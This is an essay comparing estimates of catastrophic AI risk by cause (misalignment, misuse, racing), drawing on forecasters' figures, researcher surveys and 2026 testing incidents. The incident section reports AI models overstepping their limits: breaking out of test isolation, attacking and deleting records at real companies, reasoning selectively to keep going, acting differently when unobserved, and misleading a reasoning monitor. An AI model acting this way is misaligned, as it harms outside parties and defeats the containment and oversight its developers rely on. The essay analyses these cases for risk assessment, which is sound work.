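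In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a program director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the risk of human extinction caused by AI from 40–50% to 5–8%. The new figure assumes no further progress on alignment. Transformer attributes the cut partly to his finding current models better aligned than he had expected. If nothing else changed, his old estimate attributed 80–90% of the risk to the difficulty of alignment. It isn't clear how much of the remaining 5–8% he would attribute to misuse.

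Stuart Russell, a professor of AI, agrees that people could build safe AI, but he said in December 2025 that companies won't do it without regulation. He thinks they would have to make their systems millions of times safer to match the standard people expect for other dangers, such as nuclear reactors. His view is close to Greenblatt's, and he disagrees with anyone who thinks companies will fix the remaining problems in the ordinary course of business.

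In *AI as normal technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, and they think the usual idea of superintelligence is incoherent. They expect people and organizations to stay in control, and they see accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment as the kinds of risk that come with other technologies. They warn against drastic measures that assume an uncontrollable superintelligence. Their advice depends heavily on the slow timetable, so anyone who accepts Christiano's one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year of development at full speed can't rely on it.

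### Critch's 85%

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who worked at MIRI in 2015 and 2016, expects disaster even if alignment succeeds. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, a 2024 post about why he started a healthcare company, he gives humanity a 15% chance of surviving the development of AI and divides the other 85% into two parts.

| | Loss of control over one of the first AGI systems | Extinction by "industrial dehumanization" |
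|---|---|---|
| Probability | 35% | 50% |
| When most of it becomes unavoidable | by 2030 (28 points) | 2030–2040 (40 points) |
| When the last people die | before 2040 | 2040–2050 |

Critch uses the term "industrial dehumanization" for the process by which an economy gradually stops needing people and stops serving them. He separates the industries that make and maintain machines, such as mining, construction, manufacturing and freight, from those that serve only people, such as healthcare, farming and education. After the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do roughly what people can do, companies could automate all of the machine industries and sell to one another. The industries that serve people would shrink, and people would eventually die of pollution, resource depletion, war or a combination of these.

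AI systems needn't disobey anyone for this to happen. Critch expects 1–10% of people to tolerate the process and gain power from it until it kills them too. He calls their attitude "successionism", the acceptance of machines as humanity's replacement. They may care only about their own goals, as tobacco companies do when they get rich by making others sick, or think only about the next few years. They may also believe humanity deserves to end, or regard AI systems as humanity's children. Based on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, Critch says that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, are comfortable with human extinction in the service of other goals.

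In a comment under *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, another copy of the post, Critch explained that he would count extinction through industry in the 35% if a loss of control led to it. So the 50% covers only futures in which people keep control of the early systems. Those futures have a combined probability of 65%, and 50 of those 65 points, or 77%, end in extinction. If perfect alignment prevented every loss of control, and the additional futures under human control faced the same odds, total risk would fall from 85% to 77%. The same calculation on Christiano's figures gives a fall from 46% to 31%. Preventing industrial dehumanization without reducing the risk of losing control would lower Critch's total to 35%.

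Critch thinks politics could reduce the 35% as well. He expects the most help from a law that allows most uses of AI but strictly forbids fully automated AI research. He thinks avoiding the other 50% would require a worldwide agreement to keep the human industries alive permanently. His own company uses AI to collect patients' records and help them prepare for appointments, and he hopes that healthy businesses of this kind will lobby for human interests. He therefore has a financial interest in this remedy, though he says the remedy would take much more than one company.

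The 50% is hard to accept. One reader pointed out that technology able to run an economy without people would also offer much faster ways of killing them. Critch agreed about extinctions that finish within ten years, but said that his slow version could take until 2050. Another reader thought that most economic and political power belongs to people who strongly oppose extinction. On that view, the difficulty is getting them to agree that it's happening, and they would have years to notice, with capable AI to help them. Critch's evidence doesn't settle this, because colleagues who say over lunch that humanity should make way for machines would not necessarily run a steel company on that principle. For the 50% to be right, the other 90–99% of people would also have to fail to stop them for a decade or more.

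The economic half of Critch's argument seems stronger than the half about motives. *Alignment is not all you need* argues, without relying on successionists, that once AI produces all the wealth, people have no bargaining power to insist on decent treatment. Companies could bring this about by trying to stay in business. David Duvenaud, a computer science professor at Toronto who used to lead a team at Anthropic, similarly thinks that competition could take control away from people even if every AI system faithfully served its operator. He puts the chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100 at 70–80%.

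### The same recklessness under different headings

Byrnes and Critch both worry about developers who think AI should replace humanity. Byrnes thinks such a developer might build an independent AI that escapes and takes over. Critch's 50% estimate includes the outcome if the developer instead runs a company with obedient AI. Belrose and Pope's 1% estimate would probably exclude both cases.

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts described the underlying difficulty long before most of these estimates. *Misalignment and misuse* (Grace, 2020) defines misuse as a bad outcome that the people involved wanted, misalignment as one that the AI wanted and its creators didn't, and an accident as one that nobody in power wanted and that happened through error. She thinks these categories are less helpful for specific scenarios. In one likely scenario, AI gives some people what they want by using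 up distant or future resources that those people don't care about.

In Grace's example, a man called Bob gets a great business while a misaligned AI gets the future. Suppose, for instance, that Bob lets an AI system run his company and keep most of the profits after his death. It makes him rich, and he doesn't care what it does with the money in fifty years' time. If enough people make the same bargain, AI systems end up owning nearly everything. This isn't quite misuse, because Bob didn't exactly want that outcome, but it's hard to call it an accident when he wasn't deceived and nothing malfunctioned. Grace says that the choice required both that Bob be a misuser and that the AI be misaligned. In the ending that AI Impacts published, she calls this "a natural way for the future to be destroyed in an economy".

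Racing crosses the categories even more often. In each of these invented cases, somebody acts because a rival might get there first.

| What the competitor does | What happens | Usual heading |
|---|---|---|
| A government attacks its rival with obedient AI weapons before the rival can catch up | Most people die | Misuse, or mass death without takeover |
| A government uses obedient AI to take power everywhere | A permanent dictatorship | Misuse for seizing power |
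| A company skips a safety check that would have taken a year | The system takes over | Misalignment |
| A company gives its AI a fierce goal of its own because such systems win more contracts | The system escapes | Takeover for Byrnes, out of scope for Belrose |
| Companies automate everything because those that don't go bankrupt | People lose the means to live | Industrial dehumanization |

An agreement that removed the fear of the rival would make all five less likely. Better alignment methods would clearly help with only one, the skipped check, and only if they were quick enough to use. So two forecasters could agree on how much danger racing causes and still publish opposite splits, because one imagines it ending in a rogue system and the other in a war. Christiano's 24 points without a takeover and the reviewer's 8% probably both include a lot of risk from racing, as do their takeover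 figures. None of these authors has published a figure for racing, which would have to combine the racing risk under every heading.

### What better alignment does for a misuser

Whether alignment research reduces misuse depends on who is misusing the system. Most developers want their systems to refuse a customer who asks for help with a bioweapon, so an aligned system should refuse. Garriga-Alonso thinks that tricks for getting around such refusals work by confusing the model about how to weigh being helpful against avoiding harm, rather than by turning it evil. If so, a better-aligned model should be harder to trick, though he notes that greater capability alone hasn't reliably had this effect.

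That protection disappears when the misuser controls the training. Leike warns that the techniques that make models behave well could easily make them malicious, and that an equally intelligent evil version of Claude would be "pretty easy" to produce. A dictator who commands an AI company, or a thief who can retrain a stolen model, would therefore benefit from each improvement in alignment methods.

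Unreliable AI may deter people who would misuse it. Carlsmith's formula for a company deciding whether to deploy a system also applies to a coup. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a general gains 10 from a coup if his AI soldiers obey him and loses 30 if they turn on him. If he thinks they are 60% likely to obey, the coup's expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −6, so he doesn't attempt it. If better alignment raises his estimate to 95%, the expected value is 8.

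On the reviewer's figures, this effect wouldn't have to be large to matter. Perfect alignment would remove the 2.6 points of takeover risk, but there would be no gain if it also raised the other risks by about a third, from 8% to 10.6%. The philosopher Will MacAskill, whose summary of the problem the reviewer endorses, puts the risk of AI takeover between 1% and 40%, and adds that the best ways of reducing it shouldn't make human coups and concentrations of power more likely.

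Developers could train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, whoever gives the order. But such a system has to overrule the people in charge of it on its own judgment, and a system with mistaken values might overrule them when they were right. Barak's research aims for something closer to obedience, in machines that have good values but don't "legislate from the bench" like a judge who makes law instead of applying it. That would probably make a rogue system less likely, but safety would depend more on the good character of whoever gives the orders.

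## Surveys that asked researchers for the split

Researchers who publish their own estimates draw the lines between misalignment, misuse and racing differently, so their splits are hard to compare. In a survey, at least, everyone answers the same question. People working on AI risk answered questions about causes in two surveys in 2020 and 2021, and a larger panel of experts did so in 2025.

### Two questions about the same disaster

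In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. In both, he asked how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been". One question gave the cause as "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research", and the other as "AI systems not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended".

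Bensinger invited MIRI's research team, people who had recently left OpenAI, and researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). Forty-four people (38%) replied, one of them with only ranges. The mean answers were about 30% to the research question and 40% to the intentions question, and the medians were 20% and 30%. The averages by organization in this table come from the individual answers, which Bensinger published without names.

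| Affiliation | People | Research question (mean) | Intentions question (mean) | Intentions question (range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 5 | 70% | 80% | 66–98% |
| None given | 16 | 33% | 45% | 3–95% |
| CHAI or UC Berkeley | 2 | 39% | 39% | 15–63% |
| Open Philanthropy | 4 | 16% | 35% | 6–50% |
| Future of Humanity Institute | 10 | 19% | 27% | 10–56% |
| OpenAI | 6 | 13% | 21% | 2–30% |

The lowest answer to the intentions question from MIRI is more than twice the highest from OpenAI. But the groups are tiny, and people within most of them also disagreed a lot. No respondent gave DeepMind as their affiliation.

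### What the gap between the answers means

Bensinger asked people to compare our future with that of a world that made a huge effort on technical safety, such as one where ten thousand top researchers worked as emulated minds for 200 subjective years before anybody built AGI. Answers to the research question therefore estimate how much risk such an effort would remove, while answers to the intentions question estimate the risk from misalignment given the effort people actually expect. Subtracting the first from the second gives a rough estimate of the risk that would remain despite the research, about 10 of the 40 points in the mean answers.

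Respondents gave several reasons why systems might still go wrong after all that work. One thought that the people building AGI might not follow the research. A MIRI respondent, who answered 26% and 66%, said that the builder might apply the solution badly or not at all, that safe systems might always be less capable and lose out to unsafe ones, or that alignment might be impossible. The gap between the two answers therefore includes the risk that alignment can't be solved, as well as the risks from careless builders and racing.

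A respondent at OpenAI, who answered 15% and 30%, imagined the researchers handing a blueprint to whoever was building AGI. If the researchers built it themselves, the two answers would be the same. The 15-point gap therefore depends entirely on what the builders do with the research.

Most respondents saw a much smaller gap. The median difference was 5 points, and 12 of the 43 people who gave single figures account for more than four fifths of the average difference. Nine gave the same answer to both questions.

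Five people gave a higher answer to the research question than to the misalignment question, which seems odd if technical research can only prevent misalignment. But one of them thought that a truly massive research effort might also prevent failures of coordination, including nuclear war and authoritarian rule. If so, subtracting the research answer from the misalignment answer understates how much misalignment would remain after the research. Suppose somebody answers 30% to both questions, but 10 points of the research answer are for wars that better technology would have prevented. Research then prevents only 20 points of misalignment and leaves 10, although the difference between the two answers is zero.

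The wording affected the answers in other ways too. A respondent at the Future of Humanity Institute gave 50% on the intentions question but said a narrower reading would make it about 15%. The higher figure included futures that fall short because nobody ever builds sufficiently advanced AI. A MIRI respondent who answered 96% expected that many deployers wouldn't care what their systems did, but still counted the results as unintended because even careless deployers wouldn't expect instant death. Otherwise this person would have answered about 85%, so about 11 points of the estimate count as misalignment but come from reckless deployment.

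### Dividing one catastrophe among five scenarios

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, asked more directly about shares. In August 2020 they wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied (56%). Respondents were to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and give the probability of each of these scenarios:

- A single hostile system quickly becomes able to dominate the world.
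- Several systems, accidentally trained to seek influence, end human control.
- Systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence.
- People fight a catastrophic war that developments in AI made possible.
- Somebody deliberately misuses AI outside such a war.

The median answer for each scenario was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. The median respondent gave the three misalignment scenarios a combined 50%. So even people who worked on AI risk put about half of the probability outside the kind of takeover that the field discussed most. Many of the "other scenarios" that respondents described had no public write-up.

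Respondents disagreed a lot, even though the medians were similar. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more, and 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios. On average, answers were 9 to 18 percentage points away from the mean for their scenario. If respondents had split evenly into six groups, each certain of a different answer, the figure would have been about 28. Respondents also had little confidence in their own estimates, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 (answered at random) to 6.

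None of the scenarios was about racing, though a race could lead to any of them. One reader took the shares at face value and calculated that work on cooperation would be half as important as work on the hardest form of alignment. Clarke replied that kinds of work don't match scenarios one to one, and that some kinds of cooperation would make both misalignment and war less likely. The shares overlap, as they do when epidemiologists attribute disease to smoking and diet.

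The survey's respondents also estimated the total probability of an existential catastrophe from AI, with a mean of 23% and a median of 10%. When asked to assume that people associated with effective altruism, longtermism and rationality did no further work on AI safety or governance, they gave a mean of 32% and a median of 25%. Based on the medians, this work removes more than half the risk, but based on the means it removes less than a third. Many respondents probably did such work themselves, so they had a reason to think well of it.

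These totals are hard to reconcile with Bensinger's results. Only nine months later, his respondents gave misalignment alone a mean of 40%, while the 23% also covered war and misuse. MIRI staff were 5 of the 27 people who gave an affiliation in his survey, compared with 1 of 43 in the earlier one. Leaving out MIRI staff and everyone who gave no affiliation lowers the 40% to 28%, still above 23%.

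The answer format may explain some of the remaining difference. Bensinger let people write any number, whereas the 2020 survey offered fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem more normal. Bensinger's survey also followed a public discussion in which he argued that the risk was high, and some respondents had probably read it.

### The expert panel of 2025

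*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the latest survey to give separate probabilities for misalignment, misuse and racing. It surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025. For each of 24 risks, the experts estimated the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 if organizations and governments continued their current practices, and again if they made "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the danger. The table shows the five risks most relevant to the split.

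| Risk | Current practices | Pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics (racing) | 16.6% | 7% |

Misuse for weapons and cyberattacks ranks slightly above misalignment, and racing ranks about level with misalignment. In the 2020 survey, misalignment accounted for about half the total, and war and misuse had much smaller shares. The experts also thought modest efforts would cut the danger from racing by more than half and the danger from misalignment by slightly less than half.

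Much of this apparently large shift toward human causes probably comes from how the panel defined a catastrophe, which included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. A cyberattack could cost $100 billion without permanently harming humanity's future. By contrast, most misalignment scenarios in the 2020 survey involved humans losing control altogether, which is less likely by 2030. Forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at about 800 million deaths have produced estimates of only 0.01–0.35% for the same period.

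The categories also overlap. "Dangerous capabilities" covers mass harm from misuse, misalignment or accident. A catastrophe caused by a company rushing out an unsafe system to beat a rival could count as dangerous capabilities, misalignment and racing. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines misalignment to include AI that acts against ethical standards, so a system that obediently helped a dictator might also count as misaligned. The experts gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5% chance even with pragmatic efforts. Those chances add up to more than 120%, so they can't be shares of a single total.

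Even the order of the top risks is uncertain. The 95% interval for weapons and cyberattacks runs from about 15% to 28%, and the one for racing from 12% to 22%. The experts rated only the risks they knew about, which left between 34 and 163 people per risk, and specialists may be especially worried about their own subject. Saeri and colleagues add that experts who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than their peers, and that experts often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do. (The superforecasters who answered Carlsmith's premises were also much less worried than he was about the final steps.)

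The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports on another expert panel, which includes superforecasters. The institute asked the panel about a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population, and about one that AI directly causes. Those questions separate AI from other dangers, but not misalignment from misuse.

### Where safety leaders want more effort

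The respondents to a February 2026 survey are a closer match to those of 2020, though the survey asked about the split in terms of resources instead of probabilities. They were 59 people about to attend a meeting for leaders in AI safety and existential risk, and their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. Forty-three wanted the field to put more resources into preventing people from using AI to take power. Overall, respondents leaned slightly toward putting fewer into preventing takeover by misaligned AI, mainly because of those who expected AGI after 2032. Only 15% put technical safety research among the three areas that most needed a large increase.

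Their answers don't show that they thought a human takeover was more likely. A person could consider misalignment the larger danger and still want the next researcher to work on something few people study. One respondent said their answers mostly reflected how neglected each problem was. A critic complained that the organizers had chosen guests with similar views and sent them reading that emphasized the danger of human takeover. An organizer replied that many guests had probably answered before they read it, and that the other guests had voted for some of the most popular essays on the subject. The survey is still reasonable evidence that people who work on AI risk now take obedient AI in the wrong hands more seriously than their past spending suggests.

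### Who answers and how the question is put

People who work on AI risk are much more worried than AI researchers in general. According to Tech Brew (2025), a University College London team surveyed more than 4,200 AI researchers in summer 2024, and 54% thought AI had more benefits than risks. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3% of them said existential risk was what worried them most.

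Surveys of the wider field have selection problems too. AI Impacts sent its 2023 survey to about 20,000 researchers and got 2,778 responses. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among those who declined. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports his objections that many of the questions took the point of view of people worried about extinction, and that some told respondents to assume that machines would eventually outperform humans at every task.

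The audience can affect the answers greatly. The 2023 survey asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and the mean answer was 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% on a similar question, which people answered before an event at Harvard. They had chosen to attend, but they also answered more than two years later, chose from ranges instead of writing a number, and saw the word "unimpeded" added to the question, so nobody can tell how much each difference contributed.

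Asking for a single main cause can also exaggerate a split. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 AI models the 2023 question and had them choose one of four causes. Loss of control over AI made up 88% of answers and an AI race 10%, while malicious use was almost never chosen. But a forecaster who gives loss of control 40% and the other two 30% each would also choose loss of control every time. The models are probably also repeating what people have written, since 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters.

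Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that the experts least concerned about AI risk were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts, so it would be a mistake to treat them as neutral. They may be unconcerned because they haven't heard the arguments, or they may not have looked for the arguments because the danger seemed remote. A sample of safety researchers leaves out most of these people, while a sample of all AI researchers includes many who have never thought about how misalignment differs from misuse.

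## What the 2026 testing incidents show about each cause

Survey respondents divided the blame for hypothetical disasters. The accidents that AI companies had to explain in 2026 were far smaller than any catastrophe in the surveys, but they were real, so investigators could examine what the AI systems and the people had each done wrong.

In September, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers four cases from security tests of its Claude models. Each test was a "capture the flag" exercise, in which a model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden text. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and the models attacked real organizations. One model published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. Another copied a company's user data in bulk and deleted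 records.

Other developers reported similar events. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how the company's models got past the controls meant to isolate them during a test and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also hacked another company during testing. The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

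### One mistake, three models

Anthropic's explanation changed within two months. In July it called its first three incidents closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that their targets were simulated. In September it judged that the models had also been misaligned, and conceded that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. By then, researchers had restarted the models partway through the incidents, changed the evidence they saw, and checked whether they acted differently.

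The researchers found two faults, to different degrees, in the three models they studied in depth. One was biased reasoning, or reading evidence selectively in ways that justify carrying on. The other was recklessness, which here describes the model, not the people who deploy it, and means pursuing a task even when this could do harm.

Claude Mythos 5 had considerable evidence that it was on the real internet. When the researchers made that evidence clearer, it mentioned possible real-world harm more often but behaved much as before, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared a name with the fictional target. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often.

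The third, an internal research model, concluded that it was on a replica of the whole internet, then worked out that it wasn't and stopped. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes Anthropic's July statement that this was the behavior it most wanted to see, along with a warning against drawing conclusions from three isolated incidents. That warning was wise, because the same model kept attacking in most of the later reruns.

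The same human mistake contributed to both models' incidents, since none of the prompts listed which systems were off limits. Better instructions would probably have stopped Opus 4.7, and one sentence about those limits might have been enough. They probably wouldn't have stopped Mythos 5, so its behavior is much more of an alignment problem.

### Whether one fix would have been enough

Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the isolation had worked as intended. Even with the connection open, the models would also have avoided the harm if they had stopped at the first good evidence that a target was real. Either fix would have been enough, so each cause accounts for 100% of the damage if the other is left unchanged. These incidents therefore belong in the mixed category, like the invented forecaster's 17 points.

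In two other incidents, the planned isolation wouldn't have been enough even if it had worked. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorized actions.

| Incident | State of the isolation | Would the planned isolation have prevented it? |
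|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's four | Open by mistake | Yes, in Anthropic's view |
| UK AI Security Institute | Open on purpose | No, because the plan included internet access |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Closed, but the models got past it | No |

Perfect alignment would have prevented all of the 2026 incidents, but this is nearly true by definition, since nobody intended the break-ins. The OpenAI case is the hardest to classify. Stronger barriers might have held, so one could blame the company for weak ones. But the barriers had to contain systems that are good at breaking through them, which gets harder as the systems improve. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the incident showed that isolated computing environments alone couldn't contain highly capable models.

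People also set the task and switched off the safeguards that normally limit Claude's help with cyberattacks, which is standard in tests of this kind. Constellation Research reports the objection that neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's models would have broken in without prompting. This is a fair point about motive, because Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond the exercise. It is a weaker defense of their conduct, because being told to attack a practice target does not excuse attacking a real one.

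The accidents were rare. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in its first search, and TechSpot reports that the three incidents found in that search spanned six runs, or about one in 23,500. In a simulated replication, however, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time. The exercise had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. Very few of the 141,006 runs probably put a model in that position, so the low accident rate is weak evidence of how often a model would hold back in such a situation.

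### What OpenAI did once it knew

Immediately after the Hugging Face incident in July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models on its research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then restored these uses one at a time. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026), OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold. It also expanded its monitoring, which it estimates adds about 20% to the computing cost of whatever it monitors.

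Despite these measures, a research model gained limited internet access on September 20, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. According to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报, an automatic alarm went off within 15 minutes, and OpenAI considered the event less serious than the earlier ones. The company decided not to resume the training run involved. The run's reward system already penalized this sort of escape, so OpenAI planned a new run with additional alignment measures. ChatGPT and OpenAI's other public products kept running.

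OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces new safety pressures*). The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and the company had to weigh that persistence against unauthorized behavior.

OpenAI showed real restraint here despite strong commercial reasons not to, but only briefly. The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, and the first covered only part of the company's training. In Greenblatt's Plan C, the leading company spends two to nine months on misalignment. Holding back the largest run may have delayed OpenAI more than either pause did, but the delays it has announced are still closer to an ordinary setback than to a change of strategy.

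OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, sets out the rules that followed. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the barriers. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. Models must pass a review before they move from research to staff use, and another before release.

OpenAI has also started to write safety cases, the evidence-based arguments that Carlsmith wants governments to require. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, calls them an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings new behavior.

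Many of these rules concern containment and would have helped in the 2026 incidents. They don't make the next model less likely to try to escape, so their value depends on barriers improving at least as fast as the models. The September escape came about a month after OpenAI announced the previous set of improvements.

### Going ahead with a known problem

Anthropic's September assessment also describes an unresolved problem in newer models that the company had already deployed. In the simulated replication, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic calls the newer models' rates "concerning" and hasn't found a definitive root cause. Its pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe in Mythos 5.

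It considers the models safe enough to use because ordinary customers don't instruct Claude to carry out a cyberattack and the released models have safeguards the tests lacked. It adds that the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation. This makes it unclear how far the 30% applies to real situations.

The company has tested part of this argument, and its new live monitors reliably caught the behavior. The filters on Claude Fable 5, another of its models, would have blocked all three main incidents, and those in its coding product's automatic mode would have blocked two. But a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real.

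That failure matters because the same reasoning misled both the model and the monitor. Safeguards that fail together provide less protection than one would expect from their separate success rates, which was also the objection to Greenblatt's 50%-to-5% guess.

In Carlsmith's model, Anthropic would be a knowing deployer, since it has measured the problem and accepts what remains of it. Whether it is also reckless depends on how good the safeguards are. Anthropic is judging its own product, though it has agreed to give the nonprofit evaluator METR wide-ranging access to investigate the incidents independently.

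OpenAI faced a similar choice about a model that had pursued misaligned actions while OpenAI staff were using it. Before redeploying the model, OpenAI replayed some of those situations with new monitoring. The monitoring caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be low in severity. In one of the missed cases, the model tried and failed, without a good reason, to get into computing resources that belonged to other employees. The harm was trivial, but the attempt itself still seems concerning.

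### Limits that rivals would share

OpenAI said its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". On November 30, in *People must remain in control of the future*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies share that burden by agreeing on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

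The proposal follows the logic of Carlsmith's stag hunt, and it doesn't assume that alignment is the only problem. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the warning that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity as the yardstick, following OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability pᵢ to each word that actually comes next in a text of N words, then

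loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

perplexity = e^loss

A model that gave every correct word a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better. Pachocki suggests that companies commit not to cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a particular milestone.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's loss figures and offering to work on shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) thinks loss is an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, because it misses much of what makes models capable, companies could easily game it, and a limit based on it would push them toward more reinforcement learning. Loss covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model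 learns to predict text, so the reinforcement learning that comes afterward doesn't affect the score.

Kaplan's third objection matters most for dividing the blame. A limit that moved effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning, the stage that worries Christiano, could slow the race while making alignment harder.

Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI hasn't said where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The deal in *AI 2040* relies on governments verifying each other's compliance. Without something similar, OpenAI's proposal is evidence that two leading companies want to coordinate, but not that they can.

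### What the incidents do to the estimates

The 2026 incidents are small examples of the warning shots Carlsmith expected, and companies responded to them. This is relevant to his fourth premise, that misaligned systems will cause a trillion dollars of damage.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much that might matter. Suppose premise 4 is false exactly when the world responds adequately, and the responses of 2026 were twice as likely in such a world as in one that fails. Carlsmith's 65% for the premise then falls to 48%, and his total falls from 5.1% to 3.8%. But the incidents also bear on premise 3, which is mainly technical, because models did things their developers had tried to train out of them. If this raised premise 3 from 40% to 50%, the total would go back up to 4.7%, close to the original figure, but more of the risk would come from the difficulty of alignment.

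The factor of two may be too high. Pausing for 11 days is much easier than giving up a lead for a year, so a world that won't do the second could easily do the first. The incidents were also hard to notice. 北京商报 reports that two of the affected companies noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. Anthropic's fourth incident happened in January, but the company found it only in August, after its first search had missed it. Carlsmith's hope depends on people noticing failures, and in these cases they had to search old records to find them.

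The incidents provide little evidence about the systems that MIRI and Greenblatt fear most, those that can hide their aims. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence or evade oversight. Mythos 5 may not have been entirely straightforward, however, because it was more willing to admit possible harm when the researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers. Anthropic's examination of the model's internal activity also weakly suggested that its statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state. Neither finding is good evidence that the model had a hidden goal.

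The evidence about testing is stronger. Anthropic's checks before release missed a serious fault in a model that apparently wasn't trying to hide it, and they would presumably do worse against one that was. A low risk estimate that relies on current models' good test results should therefore be somewhat higher. The improvement from 80% to 30% supports a lower estimate, as does Anthropic's finding that adding alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a test not used in training. But the replication was a simulation, and the newer models' output identified it as one before they acted, so the lower score could reflect either better judgment or only a better ability to spot simulations.
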